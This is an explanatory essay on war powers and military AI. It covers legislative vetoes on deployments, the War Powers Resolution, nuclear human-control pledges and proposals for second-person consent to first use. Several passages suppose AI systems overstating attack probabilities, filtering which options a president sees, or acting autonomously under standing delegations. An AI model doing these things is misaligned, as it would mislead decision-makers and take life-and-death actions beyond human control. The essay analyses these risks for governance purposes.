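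The Bundestag has never refused a government's motion to deploy troops. It came close in November 2001, when Chancellor Gerhard Schröder combined a vote on joining the war in Afghanistan with a vote of confidence and won with 336 votes, two more than he needed.

British governments can legally go to war without a vote, though since the Iraq war of 2003 they have usually held one. On 29 August 2013, after a chemical attack near Damascus, Prime Minister David Cameron asked the House of Commons to support military action against Syria in principle. He lost by 285 votes to 272 and said at once that he would respect the result. Two days later, President Obama announced that he would seek approval from Congress. Congress had not voted by the time Russia and the United States agreed on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons.

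A statute did not stop Trump, even though an unenforceable custom had stopped Cameron. The timing was different, since the Commons voted before any British strike. Cameron, like every prime minister, also needed the Commons' support to keep his job, whereas Congress can remove a president only through impeachment. But a government can easily avoid the custom. Theresa May joined strikes on Syrian chemical-weapons sites in April 2018 without a vote, citing the need for speed and secrecy, and Rishi Sunak did the same against the Houthis in Yemen in January 2024.

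### Do parliamentary vetoes keep countries out of wars?

The cross-national evidence is mixed. In "Bringing Democracy Back In" (2015), Sandra Dieterich, Hartwig Hummel and Stefan Marschall compared 25 European countries and found that those whose parliaments had stronger war powers tended to be less involved in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Wolfgang Wagner's "Is There a Parliamentary Peace?" (2018) looked at interventions from Kosovo in 1999 to the campaign against Islamic State and found no consistent effect of a formal veto.

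Individual cases show that a veto can matter. On 1 March 2003, Turkey's parliament voted on whether to let up to 62,000 American troops use the country to invade Iraq from the north. The motion got 264 votes in favour and 250 against, with 19 abstentions. It needed a majority of those present, or 267 votes, so it failed by three. The United States still invaded Iraq, but from the south.

A veto can restrain a government even if parliament rarely uses it, because governments avoid votes they expect to lose. Suppose a government considers 40 missions, of which parliament would refuse 10. If the government foresees nine of those refusals and drops the plans, parliament votes on 31 missions and refuses one. The refusal rate is then 3 per cent, although the veto has stopped a quarter of the missions. The Bundestag's perfect record of consent may or may not be partly due to governments dropping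 missions they expected it to refuse.

There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because countries that are reluctant to fight are probably more likely to give their parliaments a veto. Germany's rule owes a good deal to its history, and Germany might have stayed out of Iraq even without the rule. The 25 countries were also all responding to the same events, so their decisions about one unpopular war provide much less evidence than 25 independent decisions would.

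Parties can also arrange votes so that the public has little influence. Philippe Lagassé and Patrick Mello, in "The Unintended Consequences of Parliamentary Involvement" (2018), describe how governing and opposition parties in Canada and Germany cooperated to keep Afghanistan out of electoral politics. In 2008, for example, the Bundestag renewed the Afghan mission for 14 months instead of the usual 12, which moved the next vote past the 2009 election and gave voters less chance to hold anyone to account for the mission.

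### Libya and the meaning of "hostilities"

The War Powers Resolution does not define "hostilities", and the Obama administration used that gap in 2011. The United States began bombing Libya on 19 March and soon handed command to NATO. US forces then mostly supplied refuelling and intelligence, but their aircraft and drones kept striking targets. The resolution's 60-day limit expired on 20 May without congressional authorisation, and the operation continued until October.

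In June, Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, told a Senate committee that the operation did not amount to hostilities under the law. He based this on the combination of a limited mission, little danger to American forces, a low risk of escalation and modest military means. Senior lawyers at the Justice Department and the Pentagon reportedly disagreed. On 24 June, the House voted 295 to 123 against authorising the operation, then 238 to 180 against restricting its funding. With no majority for either course, the default in practice was that the bombing continued.

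In late 2025, the second Trump administration came close to claiming that low risk to Americans was enough by itself to exempt an operation from the 60-day limit, which Koh had not claimed. As its strikes on alleged drug boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific neared that limit, it told Congress that the limit did not apply because the strikes came largely from drones and the people on the boats could not endanger American personnel.

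Risk to troops also matters in the executive branch's test for when the Constitution itself requires a vote. Under that test, a president may act alone if the operation serves an important national interest and is not extensive enough to count as a war. Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, said at a Brookings event that the list of accepted national interests has grown so long that the first condition does little to limit presidents. To decide whether an operation counts as a war, government lawyers look for prolonged and substantial fighting, typically with American personnel at significant risk over a substantial period.

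Weapons that keep soldiers out of danger therefore make a ratifier more willing to consent and, on the executive branch's reading, can also remove the need to ask her.

### Force without soldiers

The table applies this reading to five kinds of operation and compares it with the National Security Powers Act, a bipartisan Senate bill first introduced in 2021. The bill would define hostilities to include any lethal or potentially lethal force used by or against American forces, in any domain, even if that force is remote or intermittent. The answers are estimates because no court has ruled on these cases.

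| Operation | Are American troops in danger? | Does the clock start on the executive's reading? | Would it start under the bill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months of crewed bombing over defended territory | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomous drones launched from beyond the enemy's reach | No | Probably not | Yes |
| A cyber attack on a power grid | No | Probably not | Only if it could kill people |
| Automatic air defence that destroys incoming missiles | Yes | Probably not, if it counts as self-defence | Yes, though the president could act alone at first |
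| New AI-recommended targets in a war already under way | It varies | No new clock | No new clock |

The enemy can put American troops in danger by retaliating, which might start the War Powers Resolution's 60-day clock. But the vote could come as late as two months after the decision that provoked the retaliation, and by then the public may have rallied behind the president.

Only the last row of the table would have mattered at Minab. War-powers laws mainly govern whether a country fights, and they leave most later escalation decisions to the executive. But the US law requires a report when a president substantially enlarges a combat-equipped force already in a foreign country. That requirement depends on troop numbers, so a president who doubled the number of autonomous weapons without sending more people could argue that no report was required.

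Cyber operations already have their own, weaker rules. A 2018 statute affirms that the military may conduct clandestine operations in cyberspace "short of hostilities", which implies that some attacks fall below that threshold. Another law requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees within 48 hours after a sensitive cyber operation, but does not require their consent.

Standing delegations are a harder problem. Suppose a president approves a rule in peacetime that lets software disable an enemy's ground station if it detects an attack on an American satellite. A year later the software detects one, perhaps wrongly, and acts within seconds. The president made the relevant choice when he approved the rule, before there were any hostilities to report. No general law requires Congress to consent to such a rule. An old authorisation could make the problem worse. Government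 lawyers took years to stretch the 2001 authorisation to new groups and had to defend each step. If a president let software decide which groups counted as associated forces, the list could grow without anyone making a new legal argument.

Most writing on military AI deals with weapons and targets within a war. Deeks, Noam Lubell and Daragh Murray were among the first to ask what happens when machines influence the decision to start one. "Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States" (2019) considers both systems that advise leaders on whether an attack justifies self-defence and systems that might respond without waiting for a leader. Deeks returned to systems that might act on their own in "Delegating War Initiation to Machines" (2024). Her book *The Double Black Box* (2025) argues that legislators would find either kind hard to supervise because even experts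 struggle to explain how the software reaches its results, and because the government keeps the software and its uses secret.

Toni Erskine and Steven Miller are also concerned with legitimacy in "AI and the Decision to Go to War" (2024). They expect AI to influence these decisions mostly through advice, and warn that leaders may defer to it and that nobody may be able to explain a resulting war to the public. They describe a possibility and do not claim that a government has already gone to war this way. A vote would not solve this problem if the legislature had to rely on an assessment it could neither see nor question. It would be in the same position as the reviewers who read an outdated file on the Minab school.

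### Proposals and the case for flexibility

The National Security Powers Act and a similar House bill would automatically cut off funding for offensive operations that Congress had not authorised. This would restore the default of 1973, since the president would need a majority to continue, rather than his opponents needing two-thirds to stop him. The bills would also shorten the 60-day limit to 20 days and require a fuller report within a week, and the House version would make it easier to take disputes to court. For AI, Deeks has suggested borrowing from the law on covert action, which requires the president to approve an operation personally in writing and inform the intelligence committees. That would identify a responsible person and tell some legislators what the system may do, but it would not give them a veto. Separate bills deal with the first use of nuclear weapons.

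The case for executive flexibility goes back at least to 1788, when Alexander Hamilton argued that a single leader can act faster and more secretly than an assembly. Defenders of presidential power add that with a fixed deadline, an enemy knows how long to hold out, and that cutting off funds in the middle of an operation could endanger troops. Trump has gone further and called it "totally unconstitutional" to make him seek approval after 60 days. AI strengthens the argument from speed, since a missile or cyber attack may require a response before legislators know about it.

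That argument is convincing for defence, and both bills would let the president repel a sudden attack on his own. It is much less convincing for a war that a government has threatened for weeks, as the Trump administration had before February. Congress can also move quickly, as it did when it declared war on Japan the day after Pearl Harbor.

Just Security cites a New York University review of nearly 40 presidential reports on operations described as defensive or as rescues. Thirty of those operations were over within a day or two. A 20-day limit would not have hindered any of the 30, which supports setting a short limit, but it would not have given Congress a say in them either. An exchange between autonomous systems could end much sooner, so a legislature could consent to it only in advance, when the government decides what the systems may do on their own.

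## What do pledges of human control over nuclear launch require?

All five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises have stated that people will control the use of nuclear weapons, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed the principle in November 2024. These pledges require less than they seem to. The Biden–Xi statement covers the decision to use a nuclear weapon, but AI could already have shaped what the leader believes and which responses he considers. No pledge requires the person in control to answer to the population.

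### The Biden–Xi statement

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they said it was necessary to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and agreed that both countries should develop military AI prudently. The Chinese readout contains the same nuclear commitment, as Kimball (2026) notes in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*. The two governments' accounts of a summit do not always match. After Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the American account dealt mainly with trade and the Chinese one with a broad strategic understanding, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026).

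Thubron, in *US seeks assurance from China and Russia*, reports that a State Department official had already publicly asked both countries to match the American commitment. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters in Lima that the United States and China had never made such a statement before. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), he worried about a longer-term risk, that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything about either technology. He did not claim that the statement had averted an imminent danger, since nobody was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI. The plan was to start with a simple principle and build on it. Asked whether Trump would honour the agreement, Sullivan said he had no assurances.

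The commitment is one sentence in each government's summary of a conversation. The leaders signed no treaty, defined neither "human control" nor "decision", and set up no way to check compliance. They affirmed a need to "maintain" control, so neither had to change existing practice.

China had turned down a broader commitment two months earlier. At a summit on military AI in Seoul, other governments endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" that called for human control over actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions. Asked why China had refused that text but accepted the one in Lima, Sullivan declined to speak for Beijing. One possible reason is that the Lima wording doesn't mention informing or executing. But the Blueprint covered many other subjects, and China may have objected to one of those.

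### How the other commitments differ

The Arms Control Association's fact sheet *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects the national statements. The table compares the main ones with an American law in force, a draft American law and a United Nations resolution.

| Commitment | Who made it | What people must control | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
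| NPT working paper, 2022 | United States, Britain, France | All actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions | Political pledge |
| National security AI framework, October 2024 | Biden administration | The same actions, for decisions by the president | Rule for US agencies, which a president can change |
| Lima statement, November 2024 | United States, China | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political pledge |
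| Section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 defence act | US Congress | The execution of the president's decisions | Statement of policy in a law |
| UN resolution 80/23, December 2025 | General Assembly | Nuclear command systems that use AI | Recommendation |
| Reports to the NPT conference, 2026 | United States, Russia | Informing and executing the president's decisions (US); the nuclear field in general (Russia) | Political pledges |
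| Draft defence act for fiscal 2027 | Senate committee | The decision to launch or detonate | A legal ban, if enacted |

The 2022 pledge is one of the broadest, because "informing" covers the work that leads up to a decision. The Lima statement only partly echoes it, though Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, describe it as an echo. Biden's framework, published three weeks before Lima, kept the broad wording. Liang (2024), in *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*, explains that agencies could seek waivers from some of the framework's rules but not from this one.

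Congress chose narrower wording in Section 1638. It is US policy under that section that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear decision. An officer turning a key after the president has decided could be such an action. The principle would not stop software from preparing everything the president had read before deciding.

In May 2026 the Trump administration told the NPT conference that it would keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions. This wording restores "informing" but drops the reference to all critical actions. Read literally, it might require only one person somewhere in the process of informing the president, though the drafters may not have meant to change anything.

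Russia's 2026 report to the same conference similarly describes human judgement as playing "a decisive role" in the nuclear field, with strict oversight by the country's top military and political leaders. But in December 2024 Russia opposed using terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements, arguing that international law does not define them clearly. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), supports Russia's point about definitions. It finds that states have no shared understanding even of "human control" or "human-in-the-loop".

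India and Pakistan have issued similar statements. Israel and North Korea, the other two nuclear-armed states, are not on the Arms Control Association's list.

The UN resolution urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that carry warnings to leaders and orders to forces. Under these policies, NC3 systems that use AI would stay under human oversight and never initiate a decision on nuclear use by themselves. The General Assembly cannot oblige states to comply. According to Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, the first draft of an American-led declaration on military AI in 2023 included the nuclear commitment, but the published version leaves it out.

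### What 2026 added

Before Trump's trip to Beijing in May, several analysts suggested that he and Xi reaffirm the Lima statement. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wrote that the two governments had held no follow-up talks on AI since the leaders met in South Korea the previous October. It proposed that experts from both sides discuss AI in nuclear operations. Chatham House, in *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026), suggested an AI hotline and hoped that a reaffirmation would help the NPT review conference, then under way in New York. The Arms Control Association's July list of commitments includes nothing from the Beijing summit. The review conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so, though it did prompt the American and Russian reports.

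At the September summit in Washington, Xi called for AI to stay under human control, while Trump resisted restrictions, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also planned a regular dialogue on AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence", with a meeting due by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The incident channel could help in a crisis, for example by letting a government quickly tell the other side that its software fired by mistake, but it would not ensure that a person had approved the shot.

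Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a television interview that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

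If Bessent described it accurately, the Shenzhen understanding is broader than the Lima statement, because it includes conventional operations. But being "involved" is a weaker condition than being in control. A person apparently approved the strike on the school in Minab, so that strike would have complied. The word "major" also excludes small clashes that could grow into a larger war.

### The Senate's draft law

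The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence act for fiscal 2027 would go further than any of these statements. According to the Arms Control Association, it would prohibit the use of autonomy or AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Four members of Congress from both parties sought such a ban in 2023.

For other weapons, the draft tries to specify what "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires, since the Pentagon's directive on autonomy uses the phrase without clearly defining it. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene or shut it down, and take manual control if it fails. The system would have to give them enough monitoring data and record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Such records would be very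 useful to investigators of a case like Minab, whoever was at fault.

Good records and tests require money and staff, but the draft assigns much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut by two-thirds.

The committee's draft also omits a ban on the use of AI in nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill on 2 June. Under the draft, software could not decide to launch, but it could work out which targets to hit and with how many warheads. The committee finished its work on 10 June. The draft has no legal effect unless both chambers pass a common text and the president signs it.

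### From warning to launch

The gap between deciding and informing is easier to see by following a single warning. The example here is American and simplified.

The warning starts with satellites that detect the heat of a missile's engines and ground radars that track the missile as it rises. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, explains that the existing systems are already partly automated, although people still interpret the results. In 2024, the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is a missile. Other software could compare a launch's infrared signature with those of known missiles, or detect a faulty sensor. These tools could prevent false alarms, some of which have come from equipment failures. But an operator who knows that software has already screened a track may be less inclined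 to question it.

Officers then assess whether the warning reflects a test, an accident, an attack on somebody else or the start of a nuclear war. Agahi argues that AI may detect a launch well but still lack the political and military context needed to determine whether it is a threat. Kimball cites a related warning from Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, that software which merges many sources into one picture may give leaders false confidence in that picture. US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, told Congress in March 2026 that AI was now "integral" to its mission because it helps interpret large amounts of data.

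An assessment can determine whether a leader launches, even if everyone keeps the pledge. A leader who is told that an attack is 95 per cent certain, when the evidence supports only 40 per cent, still has full control over the decision but bases it on a mistake, like the unbiased ratifier whose software overstated the odds of victory.

Next, staff prepare options. Kimball reports that some advocates of AI want algorithms to devise responses during a crisis, which is known as adaptive targeting. Suppose ten responses are available, three of them nuclear. Software ranks all ten by how many enemy launchers each would destroy and shows the president the top four, which include all three nuclear ones. The president can choose any of the four but may never learn about the other six, even if one of them was to wait for better information.

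Presidents have always chosen from lists that other people wrote, but a president can ask a general why a response is missing and dismiss him if the answer is poor. If an AI system ranks the options and nobody in the room understands its logic, the president may get no useful answer.

The president then decides alone, and the Lima statement plainly applies to that decision. Finally, the military confirms that the order is genuine and sends it to the launch crews. Section 1638 applies at this stage.

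The table shows which steps three of the commitments cover if read literally. The governments have not agreed on any definitions, so they could defend other readings.

| Step | What AI could do | Lima statement | 2022 pledge | Section 1638's human-action principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors detect a launch | Discard false tracks, flag faulty sensors | No | If the action is "critical" | No |
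| Officers assess it | Merge intelligence, estimate the enemy's intentions | No | Yes | No |
| Staff prepare options | Pick targets, rank responses | No | Yes | No |
| Leader decides | Recommend a response | Yes | Yes | No, it assumes the president decides |
| Forces carry out the order | Transmit orders, assign weapons to targets | Unclear | Yes | Yes |

As written, the 2022 pledge covers nearly everything, but its reach depends heavily on which actions count as "critical". If discarding a false track counts, the partly automated warning systems already in use are hard to reconcile with the pledge. Governments that want to keep those systems therefore have a reason to read "critical" narrowly, and a narrow reading could exempt newer software too.

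The three texts in the table also set no limit on how far in advance a person may decide to launch. A government could therefore claim that a person made the decision if a leader had approved automatic retaliation years earlier. The Soviet system known as Dead Hand, which was meant to guarantee retaliation after the leadership's death, raises this issue.

Some routes to nuclear war also begin outside this sequence. Kimball warns that autonomous weapons could threaten another country's nuclear forces, or that AI could track those forces so well that that country's leaders fear losing them and fire first. An attack on a command system that serves both conventional and nuclear forces could look like preparation for a nuclear strike. In all these cases, a human might make the nuclear decision, as the pledges require, in response to something a machine on the other side did.

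### Proposals for putting the principle into practice

The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient. Kimball proposes that the nuclear-armed states formally commit to it and add "firebreaks", which would automatically block any step towards nuclear use that a person had not approved. For example, early-warning algorithms would have no physical connection to the systems that launch weapons. Governments would also keep AI from selecting nuclear targets, both in advance and during a war.

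These measures deal with different steps. A physical gap would stop a false alarm from launching missiles directly, but an officer who believed the alarm could still pass it on. A ban on AI targeting would deal with the options stage. Neither would do much about a mistaken assessment. Kimball's proposal to move away from plans for prompt retaliation would probably help more with that, since it would give leaders time to find out whether an attack was real.

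The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, recommends in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that every nuclear-armed country carry out regular, independent reviews of how an accident, a misunderstanding or an unauthorised person could cause a launch, to find weaknesses before a crisis. With AI, reviewers can no longer safely assume that systems mostly behave as designed or that engineers can test them adequately. The reviews would also extend beyond launch systems to intelligence analysis, cyber operations and decision support, where AI is already in use.

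A review could test whether officers catch errors, which a written pledge cannot show. Reviewers might insert wrong assessments into an exercise and count how many the officers reject. If officers accepted 19 out of 20, requiring their approval would offer little protection, even if an officer was always present.

Outside government, Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, written by an American and a Chinese author, considers what the United States and China could do about acceptable uses of AI in national security. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that cooperative security agreements should turn the political principle of human control into operational safeguards.

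### Could anyone verify compliance?

Verifying limits on software is much harder than counting missiles. Kimball argues that states could monitor a freeze on strategic launchers largely from a distance. The United States and Russia each have fewer than 800, and China has about 550, including empty silos. A satellite can photograph a silo but not the program that ranks a president's options. Even an inspector with access to the computers could not be sure that the owner wouldn't install different software the next day.

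No state is likely to let a rival's inspectors examine its nuclear command system, because they might learn how to disable it. A physical gap between warning and launch systems would be easier to describe in an agreement than a limit on an algorithm, but inspectors would still have to enter some of the most secret sites in the country to confirm it. Kimball suggests that governments report regularly to a standing group of experts. This would at least make governments state what they are doing, although the experts would have to take much of it on trust.

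*Artificial intelligence and nuclear weapons* (2025), an article on the technology's costs and benefits, accepts that international restrictions would be hard to verify and favours limits that states impose on themselves. Such limits may be more realistic than they sound, because a leader has a strong reason to stop software from launching nuclear weapons without him, whatever his rivals do. He would gain little by secretly breaking a pledge to keep that control, unless he feared that an enemy would kill him before he could respond.

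The incentive is much weaker for assessment and planning, where AI could speed up the work and a rival might gain an advantage by using more of it. These steps therefore most need verification, but they would also be the hardest to verify, because an inspector can more easily check for a cable connecting AI to launch systems than for AI's undue influence on human decisions.

Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, is more hopeful about agreements on AI and nuclear weapons in *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). It argues that armed forces absorb technology slowly, so an agreement would not become obsolete as fast as the models do. Because much of the technology is commercial, its testing standards are partly public, and governments could refer to them without revealing secrets. This would make an agreement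 easier to write, but each government would still have to trust that the other side's secret systems met the standard. The centre also observes that governments have found it easy to disavow an AI that launches by itself, but have not yet formally committed to renouncing one.

### A human, but which one?

Leaders can accept these pledges so readily partly because the pledges protect their own authority. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, distinguishes safeguards that ensure forces obey only genuine orders from those that check the order itself, for example by requiring a second person's consent. Leaders tend to welcome the first kind because it keeps hackers and faulty systems from taking over their forces. They often resist the second kind because it constrains them, and it usually cannot take effect without their agreement.

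The Lima statement is of the first kind. It prevents a machine from taking over the decision and leaves it with whoever holds it now. In China, that is a leader who faces no competitive election. Biden also had no election ahead of him when he made the pledge, and he could still order a nuclear strike for another two months. Britain's 2022 promise of "human political control" is a little more specific, but a politician can be in control without needing anyone else's agreement.

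The pledges rule out a machine as the final decision-maker but set no limit on what Jackson and Morelli call the bias of the person who decides. A leader with a bias of 3 satisfies every pledge, as does one who has lost an election and will never face voters again. To bring the population's losses into the decision, a pledge would also have to specify whose consent the leader needs, and no nuclear-armed state has done so in the commitments listed here.

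## Should more than one person have to consent to nuclear first use?

The nuclear pledges let each country choose its own decision-maker, and in the United States that is the president alone. Sole authority is hard to avoid for retaliation. First use, a nuclear strike on an enemy that has not used nuclear weapons, usually leaves time to ask somebody else, so there is a good case for requiring a second person's consent. The proposals differ in whether that person has any reason to weigh what the public would lose. Certification by cabinet officers is probably the least disruptive proposal, but it provides the least reason to weigh those losses.

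### Who can refuse a president's order?

The president's sole authority to order nuclear use began as a restraint on the armed forces. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes how, in July 1945, the secretary of war and the army chief of staff approved the directive to use atomic bombs on Japan, with little sign that President Harry Truman took part in issuing it. That August, Truman took control of any further use, and in 1948 the National Security Council made presidential control official policy. Today the president needs no agreement from military advisers or Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020).

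To order a strike, the president contacts a command centre, usually the one at the Pentagon, and identifies himself with a code from a card called the "biscuit". Officers there turn his order into an encrypted message and can send it within a minute. Launch crews check that the order is genuine by comparing the codes in the message with codes in their own safes, but they are not told why the president gave it.

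Two-person rules for launch crews protect against a rogue officer but do little to stop a reckless president. Each squadron of 50 land-based missiles has five crews of two officers, and the missiles launch if any two crews turn their keys, even if the other six officers refuse.

Military law requires officers to disobey unlawful orders. In practice, only the senior officers at the command centre and the head of US Strategic Command would know enough to judge whether an order was lawful. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officers should respond to an unexplained order by asking for more information, not by refusing it. An officer who refuses an order that turns out to be lawful risks up to five years' confinement in peacetime and death in wartime. The president could presumably also dismiss the officer and give the order to the next in line.

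Officers are more likely to stop a president who orders a strike out of nowhere than one who orders it in the middle of a war. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner on the Joint Staff, gave Knight-Boyle the example of a strike that kills 7 million Russian civilians but saves 170 million Americans. He considers such a strike legally proportionate if planners can show that it would have that effect, so the legal check depends on their forecast.

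Senior officials have twice improvised a check on the president's power to order a nuclear strike, though neither had legal authority to block an order. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders in 1974 to consult him before carrying out a nuclear order from Richard Nixon, though Just Security's *Repairing and Strengthening Norms of Nuclear Restraint* (2022) notes that the accounts are second-hand. In January 2021, General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told officers to call him if Donald Trump gave such an order.

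### Other nuclear states

Less is known about the other nuclear states. Stone (1984), in *Common Ground*, reports that Britain's prime minister makes the final decision, consulting the cabinet if there is time, and that in France the president decides. India gives the decision to a political council chaired by the prime minister. Pakistan gives it to a body of ministers and service chiefs, though outsiders generally think the army has the most influence. Russia's president, defence minister and chief of the general staff all have briefcases for transmitting nuclear orders, but it is unclear whether the president needs the other two to cooperate. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law gives Kim Jong Un sole command and provides for an automatic strike if an attack endangers the command system. None of these countries is known to require a legislative vote.

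### A committee of Congress

In 1972, Senator William Fulbright proposed that a president should need Congress's explicit approval to use nuclear weapons first in an undeclared war. The Senate rejected it 68 to 10. Jeremy Stone, director of the Federation of American Scientists, then developed a version that did not require all of Congress to meet.

Stone's committee would have about a dozen members: the party leaders in both chambers, and the chair and senior opposition member of each of the main defence and foreign affairs committees. The president would need a majority of them to approve a strike, and they could not propose one themselves. The secretary of state would then confirm the vote to the defence secretary before the order went any further. The president could still act alone once an enemy had used nuclear weapons, and Congress could suspend the rule in a declaration of war.

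In a 1789 letter that Stone quotes, Thomas Jefferson praised the Constitution for moving the power to start wars "from those who are to spend to those who are to pay". Kant published a similar argument six years later. But seven members of a twelve-person committee could commit the whole country, and voters in most states would have had no part in electing any of them. The 1988 Los Angeles Times article *President Isn't Empowered to Use Nukes First* objected that a small committee has no more right than one person to put the nation at risk.

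The federation drafted the proposal as a bill in 1975, but nobody had introduced it by the time Stone wrote. Constitutional lawyers debated it at a conference in November 1985 (Federation of American Scientists, *Lawyers Debate Congressional Limits on First Use of Nuclear Weapons*, 1986). The proposal has never become law.

### A declaration of war

Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu want the whole of Congress to decide. Their *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* would forbid spending on a first-use strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. The president would need majorities in both chambers to strike first, whereas opponents of the Iran war need two-thirds of each chamber to override his veto.

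The bill defines first use unusually broadly, as any nuclear attack made before the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs have confirmed to the president that "there has been a nuclear strike" on the United States or its allies. Missiles still in flight have arguably not struck anything, so the bill might forbid launch on warning. It might also prevent retaliation if the first strike killed both officials, unless their deputies could confirm the strike.

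Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, noted in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A* that a war can last for years after Congress declares it, and a president might still decide on a foolish nuclear strike late in the conflict. Requiring express authorisation helps only if Congress writes the authorisation narrowly. A broad one could remain in force after the reasons for it have passed, as the 2001 authorisation against al-Qaeda did.

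Markey and Lieu first introduced the bill in 2016, when Barack Obama was president, and the Council for Livable World's *Senator Markey and Rep. Lieu Introduce the Restricting First Use* (2017) stresses that it applies to every president. As of June 2026, neither the Senate nor the House version had moved since being referred to committee in January 2025, according to the tracking site Congress Docket. The bill has no Republican cosponsors, according to Resistbot's petition *One Person Can Start a Nuclear War*. Both versions expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

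### Two signatures

Betts and Waxman (2017), in *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures*, propose a much quicker check. The defence secretary would certify that the order came from the president, and the attorney general would certify that it was legal. Either could appoint a deputy, and the rule would not apply "under conditions of enemy attack". Betts and Waxman would prefer a president to adopt the procedure voluntarily, but Congress could impose it. They expect it to stop forged orders as well as reckless ones, and to give officers a firm legal basis for refusing an order that lacks the certificates.

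That legal basis would be valuable. But neither official would have to say whether the strike was worth the harm it would cause, and the president can dismiss both. If each official would refuse a reckless order half the time and they judged independently, at least one would refuse in three cases out of four. The second signature adds no protection if both officials defer to the president.

No president has adopted the full procedure, but Representative Scott Peters's Nuclear First-Strike Security Act contains part of it. The bill as introduced in the U.S. Congress would require the defence secretary to certify to five congressional leaders, no more than seven days before a first strike, that the strike was valid and legal. This seems to allow certification minutes before launch. Rep. Gabe Vasquez said when he announced his support in April that Congress and the public "should have a say"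 (Office of Rep. Gabe Vasquez, 2026), but the bill would tell five legislators about the strike without giving them a vote. It was still in committee in June, according to PolicySoup's *The Nuclear First-Strike Security Act of 2025*.

The Iran war has made the question more urgent. In *Nuclear war shouldn't come down to just one person*, Peters (2026) cites the war as a reason to pass his bill. *Coalition Urges Congress to Stop Trump From Nuking Iran* (Kyrylenko, 2026) reports that more than 200 organisations have asked Congress to prevent a nuclear attack on Iran.

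People the president cannot dismiss may be better co-signers. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Top Scientists Release Plan for Changing US Nuclear-Use Protocol* recommends officials in the line of succession, because the government already plans to transfer launch authority to them quickly if the president dies. The Arms Control Association describes a version requiring consent from the vice president and the speaker of the House. Democrats will control the House from January, so under this version their speaker could veto a Republican president's first strike.

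### Fisher's volunteer

Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor who specialised in negotiation, proposed making the president confront the killing in person. In a passage that Boing Boing (2015) reproduces, he worried that a president would discuss nuclear war as "an abstract question", in jargon that keeps its victims out of mind. A young officer already follows the president everywhere with a case that, in Fisher's account, holds the launch codes. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in March 1981, Fisher suggested putting the code in a capsule inside a volunteer's body instead. Galchen retells the proposal in The New Yorker.

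The volunteer would carry a heavy butcher knife. To get the code, the president would have to kill him with his own hands, after telling him that tens of millions of people must die. Fisher wanted him to see "what an innocent death is". *Roger Fisher on proxy murder* reports that his friends in the Pentagon were appalled. They said having to kill someone would distort the president's judgement, and that "He might never push the button".

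Fisher's rule places a burden on the decider more directly than any other proposal. A president can leave the fighting to soldiers and the debt to later taxpayers, but under this rule he would have to kill the volunteer himself before he could launch. The rule would burden even a president who did not answer to voters. The volunteer also represents everyone who would die, including foreigners, who have no say under any voting rule. Even so, the volunteer bears most of the burden, because he dies and the president only has to live with having killed him.

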